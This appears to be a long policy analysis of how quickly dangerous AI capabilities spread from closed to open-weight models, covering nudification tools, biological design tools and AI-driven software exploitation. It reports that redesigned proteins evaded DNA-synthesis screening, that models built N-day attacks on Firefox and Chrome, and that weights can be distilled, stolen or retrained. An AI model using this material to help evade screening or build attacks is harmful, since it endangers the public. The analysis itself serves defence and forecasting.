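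The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. Pressure on these companies could work well against casual users such as pupils, who probably use whatever app is easy to find, but it does nothing about copies of the tools already on people's computers. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they knew exactly how officials would interpret it. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* reports that advocates for victims also object that the ban protects only people who are identifiable in the image.

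### Biological design tools

A *biological design tool* is an AI model trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, that predicts how molecules behave or proposes new ones. Researchers use these tools to look for drugs and vaccines, but a few could also help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous.

Universities produce most of the published AI biological tools, and many need only modest computing to build, so comparing open models with a few closed leaders makes little sense. In 2025 RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an index of the tools' risks. They found 1,131 tools, selected 57 of the most advanced, and scored each on the misuse it could assist and on its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning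 high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, over 60% of the tools in the highest class are open source, which is at least eight of the 13.

Epoch AI's first survey of biological AI models, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* by Villalobos and Atanasov, covered more than 360 models and found safeguards on fewer than 3% of them. Its later *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading general-purpose language models.

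| | Share of the 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model is public | 58% |
| Training data are public | 46% |
| Weights are public | 23% |
| Available only through the developer's service | 3.8% |
| Has any documented safeguard | 3.2% |

Among frontier language models, 95% have safeguards. Among the specialised biological models the figure is 1.4%, or about 17 models.

How open the field appears depends on which row of the table is used. Code without weights is of little use unless the user can retrain the model, but retraining costs less here than for a large language model, and almost half of the developers share their data. The safeguards figure may be slightly too low, because AI software read most of the papers and people checked only the entries recorded as having a safeguard. The figure also covers many models that need no safeguards. Even among the 57 advanced tools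 in the index, 51% required no immediate action. The eight or more open tools in the "Red" class are therefore a better indication of the danger than the thousand or so models without safeguards.

Some developers leave dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute excluded certain viral sequences when it trained Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. Certain viral sequences were also excluded from the training data for the open-weight version of ESM3, a protein model. Epoch AI did not test whether such exclusions work, and warns that when the weights are public, further training can recover what the developer left out.

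Even after pathogen data are excluded, a model may learn things from harmless organisms that also apply to dangerous ones, because all living things share ancestry. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* treats the extent of this as an open question. If a model learns about pathogens mainly from pathogen data, withholding a small set of viral sequences could reduce the risk without much hindering other research. If it can learn the same things from distant relatives, the exclusion achieves little. O'Brien and colleagues' results from filtering the training text of language models do not answer this question, because their models learned from written descriptions of biology, while Evo 2 learned from the sequences themselves.

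Laws that require developers to give notice also tend to miss these tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that computing power may be a poor guide to how risky a biological model is, and that many research groups in different countries build such models. Among biological models whose developers report training computation, the highest figure is about $10^{24}$ operations, according to Epoch AI, which is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

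### How researchers repaired DNA-order screening

Screening DNA orders is a defence against misuse of design tools, because most people would have to order DNA to make what a tool designs. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences. A protein-design tool can propose a protein that may work like a dangerous one but has a different sequence, so the order might look harmless.

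Researchers led by Microsoft used openly available design software to redesign hazardous proteins on computers, then tested whether biosecurity screening tools could detect the new versions. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools could not do so reliably. The team generated more than 75,000 variants, and thousands went undetected, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

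Before publishing in *Science* on 2 October 2025, the researchers worked with four commercial DNA-synthesis companies to test the screening methods and develop patches, as Horvitz describes in *The Paraphrase Project*. GlobalSpec reports that the patched software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

The variants existed only as computer predictions, and the researchers do not know how well the proteins would work, so some of the missed 3% may be harmless. However, the patch covers only orders placed with companies that install it, and screening software still starts from proteins already known to be dangerous. One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist a significant future challenge.

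The design software was open, but the need for laboratory work still gave defenders time, which the researchers used to find the weakness themselves. The dates $u_r$ and $c_r$ had passed for anyone who could operate the tools, but $m_r$, the date for materials and practical skill, had not passed for most people. Defenders against image abuse had no comparable stage at which to act.

The number of people who have to act also matters. A handful of companies could install the screening patch without waiting for a new law. Reducing image abuse required legislators to pass statutes, regulators to draft guidance, and thousands of websites to set up ways to handle requests.

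### Measuring the delay and the reach

Where the tool came first, three measurements replace the lag between closed and open models: how soon defenders noticed the risk, how long the defence took after that, and how many people the tool reached in the meantime. In the earlier notation, the time to notice plus the time to defend is the slack with its sign reversed:

$$-\text{slack} = (w - D) + p.$$

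For the US criminal ban on fake intimate images, $w - D$ was a few days and $p$ was 71 months, so better monitoring would have saved almost no time. The time to notice matters more with biological tools, because a new tool may appear in one of hundreds of academic papers, and nobody may have asked how it could be misused.

Lists of dangerous tools also go out of date quickly. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 advanced tools in the index had appeared in the 18 months before the research. At that pace, a list that is 18 months old would omit most of the advanced tools. RAND says that existing assessments are mostly static, and is developing an observatory that will continuously look for new tools and send early alerts. Alerts are useful only if someone acts on them, but Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence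 Development*, found that researchers had done much more work on assessing these risks than on practical steps to reduce them.

Reach determines how much a month of delay costs. Suppose a tool gains 1,000 users every month, nobody stops using it, and each user does the same amount of harm per month. After $T$ months the total is

$$\int_0^T 1000\,t \, dt = 500\,T^2$$

user-months. A defence that arrives after 24 months comes after 288,000 user-months of misuse, and one that arrives after 12 months comes after 72,000, a quarter as many. When a tool is spreading steadily, halving the delay prevents more than half of the early harm.

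Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai grew, averaging about 1,300 a month between November 2022 and December 2024 and reaching almost 2,400 in that final month. Downloads averaged more than half a million a month. Each month of delay in the rules therefore meant hundreds of thousands more downloads, although nobody knows how many led to a sexual image.

For biological tools, download counts are a poor measure of reach, because almost all the users are scientists doing legitimate work. Better measures are how many people could turn a design into a physical product and how many DNA suppliers would fill an order without checking it. Analysts can also track which tools others build on. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing one, and 58 of them started from ESM-2, a family of protein models. If the developers of a popular base model add a safeguard to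 its next version, it may affect dozens of later tools, although everyone can keep using the old version.

### General-purpose models as a way into specialised tools

General-purpose models can still matter for these harms by making specialised tools better or easier to use. In image abuse, for example, uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its image generator Flux. Defenders therefore cannot expect a long delay before people adapt a better open generator to imitate someone.

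Closed models can also bring an old ability to more people. Since 2025, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok have been able to post a photograph of someone and get back, in public, a version showing that person in a bikini or transparent clothing. The specialised tool DeepNude came out some six years earlier, but Grok brought the ability to people who might never have looked for a special application. The company that runs Grok can block such requests for everybody at once, which nobody could do with the copies of DeepNude.

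In biology, general models reduce the skill needed to use specialised tools. Running a design tool usually takes some programming and enough biology to know what to ask for. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, reports that researchers can give broad directions to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which then use biological design tools to carry them out. Zakaria warns that connecting these tools to general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misuse. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, calls lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk from combining the two. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that biological tools are becoming parts of increasingly automated workflows.

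If this is right, $e_r$ depends on general models even though $u_r$ and $c_r$ do not, because a novice has to wait for an agent that can operate the tool and will not refuse to. Closed agents may refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's interviews suggest that safeguards often stop well-meaning researchers, and some companies limit public access to agents that use biological tools. These restrictions hinder science, and the fact that they block honest users does not prove that they would stop a determined attacker. But as long as the restrictions hold, the gap between closed and open agents gives defenders some time before novices can use the tools.

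Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research group publishes a design tool in month 0 and specialists can use it at once. A closed agent can operate it for a beginner in month 18, and an open-weight agent can do so in month 24. Defenders then have six months to prepare for novices using the open-weight agent, but they had no such window for specialists. A defence that works against both groups, such as screening DNA orders, should therefore be ready by month 0. A planner who starts work on it in month 18, when an AI company announces the closed agent, starts a year and a half late.

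The trials with novices suggest that the agent would help much less with laboratory work than with work on a computer. A capable open agent might therefore greatly increase the number of people who can produce a worrying design, while the number who can make anything from it grows slowly. DNA suppliers would notice this first, because they would get more orders from customers who cannot explain what they want the DNA for.

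## Forecasting when a current frontier capability will spread

The design-tool example assumed that an open-weight agent would follow the closed one after six months. Real defenders have to forecast that interval on the day the closed agent appears, and the latest published gap covers only a score that an open model has already matched. On 3 December 2026 that gap was 93 days, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best closed model that day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a higher score, 368. No open-weight model had reached it, so nobody could yet measure how long open-weight models would take to match it.

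### Backward and forward gaps

A *backward gap* is measured from an open model back to the first closed model that was as good. A *forward gap* is measured from a closed model to the first open model that matches it. Once the match has happened, both cover the same period. DeepSeek R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months, which an analyst could calculate in January 2025. A defender who needed that number in September 2024 could not yet measure it.

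Defenders need the forward gap because the capability that worries them is usually the newest one. Until an open model matches that capability, they know only the gap's minimum length, which grows every day. In July 2026, for example, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a British and American government test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

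Counting only the gaps that have closed can make the lag seem to be shrinking when it isn't. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) measured how long open models took to match successive closed ones. Open models took 18 months to match GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge, at most seven months to match GPT-4o on any of three older tests, and three months to match Claude Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science. RedMonk concludes that the cycle seems to be getting faster. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and RedMonk published on 15 May, so the analysis could not have included a gap longer than 14 weeks for that model.

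### Counting the gaps that are still open

In an invented example, an analyst tracks seven capabilities that first appeared in closed models. Open models have matched four of them, after 4, 5, 6 and 7 months. The other three are still unmatched after 5, 8 and 9 months. The four completed gaps average 5.5 months, but two of the ongoing gaps are already longer than any of those four. Averaging all seven at their present lengths gives 6.3 months, which is still too short because the ongoing gaps will grow.

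Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The *Kaplan–Meier method* counts each patient for as long as the researchers observed them. For gaps, the analyst looks at each month in which a gap closed. If $n_i$ gaps had lasted until month $t_i$ and $d_i$ of them closed in that month, the share that survived it is $1 - d_i/n_i$. The estimated chance that a gap lasts beyond month $t$ is the product of these shares:

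$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

| Month | Gaps that had lasted until then | Gaps that closed | Share that survived the month | Chance of lasting beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 71% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 54% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 36% |

The six gaps in the second row include the one that has been open for five months. That gap then drops out of the count because nobody knows whether it will close in month 6, which is why the number falls from six to four. The median is month 7, the first month in which the chance of a gap lasting longer falls to half or less.

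With only seven gaps, these estimates are imprecise. If the gap that has been open for five months closes next month, the median drops to 6. The 36% in the last row has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The table also stops at month 7, because no gap has closed later than that. The analyst can tell a hospital that about a third of gaps last longer than seven months, but not how much longer.

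The method assumes that the gaps still open have the same chance of closing as the closed ones had at the same age. If they are still open because the capability is harder to copy, as may be true of long hacking tasks, then 7 months is too short. The method also assumes that the gaps are reasonably independent, but one strong open release can close several on the same day, so seven gaps may represent only two or three releases.

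### What could shorten or lengthen the next gap

Past gaps are a guide to the next one only if the conditions behind them last, and several were changing in late 2026.

Open developers can save time through distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers. In September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The report cites unnamed people who say American countermeasures have slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta instead, so countermeasures at two companies may lengthen the gap less than they first appear to. Moonshot said in July that Kimi K3's gains came from the company's own changes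 to the architecture. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but will not determine how far behind they are.

Access to chips could matter more. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of advanced computing power in data centres abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects to go twelve months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses this access entirely. The restrictions could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was planned for November, until early 2027 or later.

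A longer interval between releases lengthens the average gap even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights. If Moonshot were the only publisher and always launched two months behind, the gap would average five months with a release every six months, and eight months with a release every twelve. Releases from other publishers would shorten that average. Developers may also find ways to get the same capability from smaller models. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in November, matches models three or four times its size.

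The gap also depends on whether the leading open developers keep publishing their weights. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only as a service. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, so this is not a complete change of policy. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with state television said services running on restricted models would need no export licence. If the final rules keep that exemption, selling access abroad will be easier than publishing weights. But so far, DeepSeek and MiniMax have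 completed the procedures for open-sourcing.

Western developers would keep publishing open models if Chinese developers stopped. Nvidia and Reflection released open models in October (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*), and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. But Raschka put the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one, so open models' lag behind the frontier in general ability could grow by about that much.

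A developer can also weaken one ability before publishing a model. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. In Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody had independently verified the scores, and the restricted model still beat its predecessor. If other publishers do the same, open models will take longer to match closed ones at hacking than at general tasks. Groups with enough skill and data could shorten that delay by training the ability back in.

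Developers of open-weight models have voluntarily delayed releases only briefly. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which adds little to a gap of about six months. Closed developers have delayed longer. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for about seven months. Such a delay gives the developer's chosen partners time to prepare and keeps rivals from training on the model's answers.

A sudden jump at the frontier can open a gap much longer than the recent ones. RedMonk found that DeepSeek R1 was ahead of every model, open or closed, on a graduate-level science test when it came out. A few months later Google's Gemini jumped ahead, and open models needed almost a year to catch up. Another jump became public on 1 December 2026, when AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model had failed every time,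 according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No security staff were defending the network, so the result is weaker evidence about real companies. But when one model always fails and a later one always succeeds, forecasters have no partial successes from which to project a date.

Theft of a model's weights could close the gap overnight. The simulated company did sensitive commercial research, and the models' goal was to control its research systems, so similar attacks might one day help someone steal weights. A state that stole them would probably keep them secret. The gap would then close for that state but for no one else, and public measurements would not show the theft. The gap would close for everyone only if the weights were published, as Llama's were after they leaked.

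### Catching up or falling behind

In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again, after Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test. The same month, Tom's Hardware warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

Cloutier and colleagues make the most systematic case that open models are catching up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the gap moves in cycles, in which a frontier company makes an advance, other companies work out how it was done, and open models catch up. In each new era, open models matched the first closed model in about half the time it took in the previous one. Most recently, the gap fell from 8.5 months for o1 to 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5. If it halved again, the next gap would be about two and a half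 months.

That projection depends on only two comparisons between eras, and on starting the latest era with Opus 4.5. If it starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the lag falls by less than a third. Frontier companies have also been releasing models faster, every 51 days on average in the latest era compared with every 120 days in the one before. Open models therefore took about 2.2 release intervals to catch up with o1 but 2.9 to catch up with Opus 4.5. The lag in months, which is what matters to defenders, still got shorter.

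Coding accounts for much of open models' apparent progress in catching up. In *Prediction*, the Doubleword article whose trend line reached zero on 3 December, Dborin (2026) found that open models had gone from 15 months behind on a coding index to one or two. On most of the other 17 tests, the gap had grown moderately. In hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months used different tests, so it does not show that the gap had widened again.

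The case that Chinese open models are falling behind relies more on causes than on measurements. Tom's Hardware doesn't show how it calculated its nine-month estimate, and the reports of delays at Moonshot and Z.ai come from unnamed people. Lambert expects American closed developers to pull ahead because they can train on how customers use their coding agents, and because Chinese open developers may run short of money as early as late 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later. He also says he is surprised that the closed developers' advantage in computing power had not already widened the gap.

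The measurements are better evidence about the past, but the chip rule was only two weeks old on 3 December and could not yet have affected them. A planner should therefore assign a higher probability to a long gap without ruling out a short one, because a model that was nearly finished before the restrictions can still come out at any time.

### Stating the forecast

A forecast first has to specify which capability it covers. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, and cites this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But the government test in July found Kimi K3 far behind in hacking, the capability Amodei's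 estimate covered.

The forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. One of FutureSearch's questions counts open models as having overtaken closed ones only if an open model holds first place for a total of 91 days, with tied days counting half. The median lead at the top lasts about seven weeks, so this is very unlikely to happen soon. Open models could still match a six-month-old closed model every few months, which is what defenders need to know. Their rule should use the first day anyone can download weights that reach a stated result on a stated test.

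On 3 December 2026, a planner could have written this forecast for general ability:

| An open-weight model scores at least 368 on the index Raschka used | Probability |
|---|---|
| by the end of March 2027 | 25% |
| by the end of June 2027 | 50% |
| by the end of December 2027 | 85% |

These probabilities are judgements. Fable 5.2 had come out by late November. The leading open models Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 64 to 130 days behind the frontier at launch, so a similar lag would mean an open model matches Fable 5.2 between January and early April. The median is later because those four gaps include only cases where an open model had already caught up, and because GLM-5.5 may not arrive until after March and Moonshot's Kimi K4 until the middle of the year. The last 15% allows for a halt in publishing open models or a frontier jump that rivals cannot quickly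 copy.

Defenders can use such a forecast to estimate how likely a capability is to spread before their defence is ready. In the invented data, only 71% of gaps last beyond month 5, so a defence that takes five months to prepare would be late for about two capabilities in seven, even though the average gap is 5.5 months. A defence that takes four months would be in time for 86% of them. The acceptable risk depends on the harm, and a hospital can tolerate a higher risk of a late defence against spam than against an attack that shuts down its wards.

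The forecast should also list the events that would change it. An early release of GLM-5.5, or public evidence that somebody had stolen frontier weights, would make the forecast dates earlier. The dates would become later if Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped publishing. Companies that were already renting out the restricted computing power have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences, so 17 February 2027 is a sensible date for the first review. By then it should be clearer whether Moonshot has kept its access.

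## A worked case: software vulnerabilities and open-weight models in 2026

Enough dated evidence on hacking appeared in 2026 to work through the whole calculation for one harm. The harm is that a criminal studies a published security fix, works out which flaw it repaired, and attacks people who have not installed the fix yet. The actor is a skilled criminal who can run an open-weight model and spend a few thousand dollars but has no access to a restricted closed model. The defence succeeds if users get each update before the criminal has a working attack.

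### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got its first warning in February, when Anthropic reported a set of flaws to it. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, scanning with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built software around the model so that it could write and run its own test cases. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms to be useful.

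In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that it called the first able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the partners in Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

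Mozilla tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. In all of April it fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, outsiders reported 41 of the other 152 and Mozilla found 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques. In total, Mozilla found roughly 310 of the 423 flaws with Mythos Preview, or nearly three quarters.

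Better models only partly explain the jump. Mozilla also credits the software it built around them, and its monthly fixes had already reached 60 to 70 in February and March, before Firefox 150. More than 100 people contributed code. Many of the flaws would not have been enough for an attack on their own, because Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, an isolated process that attackers usually need a second flaw to escape.

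Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported.

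Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights until about 28 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from further training. Axios reports that part of that training was practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were released only about ten weeks apart, so forecasters who wait for a larger base model could miss a jump of this kind.

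### The UK AI Security Institute's July study

In July, between the releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the UK AI Security Institute published its first public comparison of how well open and closed models can hack. It used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding flaws in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI graded 18 tasks as suitable for technical people without security training, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the test with a much larger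 budget and all 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same older models.

The second was the 32-step simulated attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11. The simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking even when new.

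AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also can't tell from a simulation why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for the next step or lose track of a long plan. The difference matters for a criminal who works alongside the model, because a person can keep track of the plan and leave individual steps to the model.

AISI estimated what a full run of the simulated attack costs at the developers' advertised prices:

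| Model | Full run of up to 100 million tokens | Average per short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The first two rows are one pair and the last two are another. The right-hand column is the better guide to the cost per success, because neither model failed on those tasks. In the left-hand column, DeepSeek's $1.19 attack gets less far than Opus 4.5's. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed. None of these sums would deter a criminal who expects thousands of dollars from a break-in, so the cost lag for this harm is zero.

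AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models, because it did no special work to improve their performance. But the simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model could do worse on a defended network.

Frontier models improved quickly up to February, and open models kept up. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a much larger jump, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat it. Planners who added four or seven months to April would have expected an open equivalent of Mythos Preview in August or November, respectively.

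### Why the estimates for hacking disagree

Estimates for GLM-5.3 fell on both sides of that range. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, published on 16 October, comes from a hacking-only version of its capabilities index. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Other testers published scores rather than a lag in months.

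| Tester | Open model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months behind |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step simulated attack | just under 7 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | its own hacking evaluation | about 4 months behind |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | hacking index | 6–7 months behind |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview |
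| Irregular, a security research firm | GLM-5.3 | multi-stage simulated attacks | 3 of 13 completed, against 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra in a similar test |

Counted back from late August, CAISI's four-month lag gives April and Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months gives February. The jump that AISI warned about falls between those dates, so the difference of two or three months between the two lags determines whether GLM-5.3 is comparable to Opus 4.6 or to Mythos Preview.

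Some of this disagreement could come from the counting rule alone. Suppose the best closed model scored 40 points in February and 80 in April, and an open model scores 50 in August. The first closed model to score at least 50 came out in April, which puts the open model four months behind. Matching it to the closed model with the nearest score, February's, gives six months. CAISI and Epoch AI may have used neither rule in exactly this form, but anyone comparing their figures should check which rule each used.

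The tests also measure different parts of an attack. Finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack, and models that are similarly good at finding flaws can differ widely at exploiting them. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed roughly as well as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, citing tests by the security company Semgrep. The same month, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) described a test in which Anthropic's models tried to trigger 18 flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Mythos Preview 14. When the models had to turn these flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.8 managed 2 and Mythos Preview 8. An open model could therefore match Mythos Preview at finding flaws and still be far behind it at building attacks.

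Longer attacks widen the gap again. The lag AISI measured was almost three months longer on its simulated network than on its short tasks. GLM-5.3 completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which was still the firm's best recorded result for an open-weight model. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on different scenarios, so the two results don't give a precise ratio.

A model can also pass a test by remembering the answer. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Memory helps less with code written after the model's training. Tests that award points for a captured file or password can also mislead. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, between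 36.4% and 83.1% of successes on one such benchmark used the flaw the task was about, depending on the model. The rest found another way in, which would still be useful to an attacker but makes the score a poor measure of skill with a given flaw.

Two of the testers sell models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with vulnerability-detection scores that it said rivalled those of the leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. It published a weaker result for ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to build a working attack. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of them, or 12%, with a two-hour limit. OpenAI reports 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a restricted model, although its time limit may have been different. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are dangerous. But a finding that a free rival nearly matches its restricted model is also bad for its business, which makes the 50 against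 56 more believable. An engineer's post on jyn.dev, *a year to fix security*, acknowledges Anthropic's financial motive and still concludes that the company is right.

### Turning a published fix into an attack

An *N-day* is a software flaw that its maintainers have fixed in public but that some users still have. A *zero-day* is a flaw the maintainers don't know about. N-days attract attackers because the fix shows where the flaw was. The *patch gap* is the time between when a fix becomes public and when a user has it.

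Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a flaw after its fix was released. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues gave six Anthropic models, with safeguards off and no internet access, 18 fixes from Firefox 148 and 149. All the fixes were in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in a web page. Each model had three attempts at each stage. Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. The researchers ran the same kind of test on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview built eight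 working attacks there, for $15,700 in total or about $2,000 each, and none of the other models built any.

Epoch AI published its own test on 29 October. It gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the code changes Mozilla had published since releasing it. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attack to read a file on their computer. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and, according to Epoch AI, cost about $1,000.

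The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 in spending. But Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a test in which the smaller open model GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into a working attack on one type of system. The test took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. Because the flaws were already public, the attack would work only on people who had not updated Chrome.

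GLM-5.3's six out of six and Mythos Preview's eight out of 18 are not comparable. Epoch AI's task was harder in some respects, because GLM-5.3 had to break into the complete browser. Xiao and colleagues ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser, so their models did not have to escape the sandbox.

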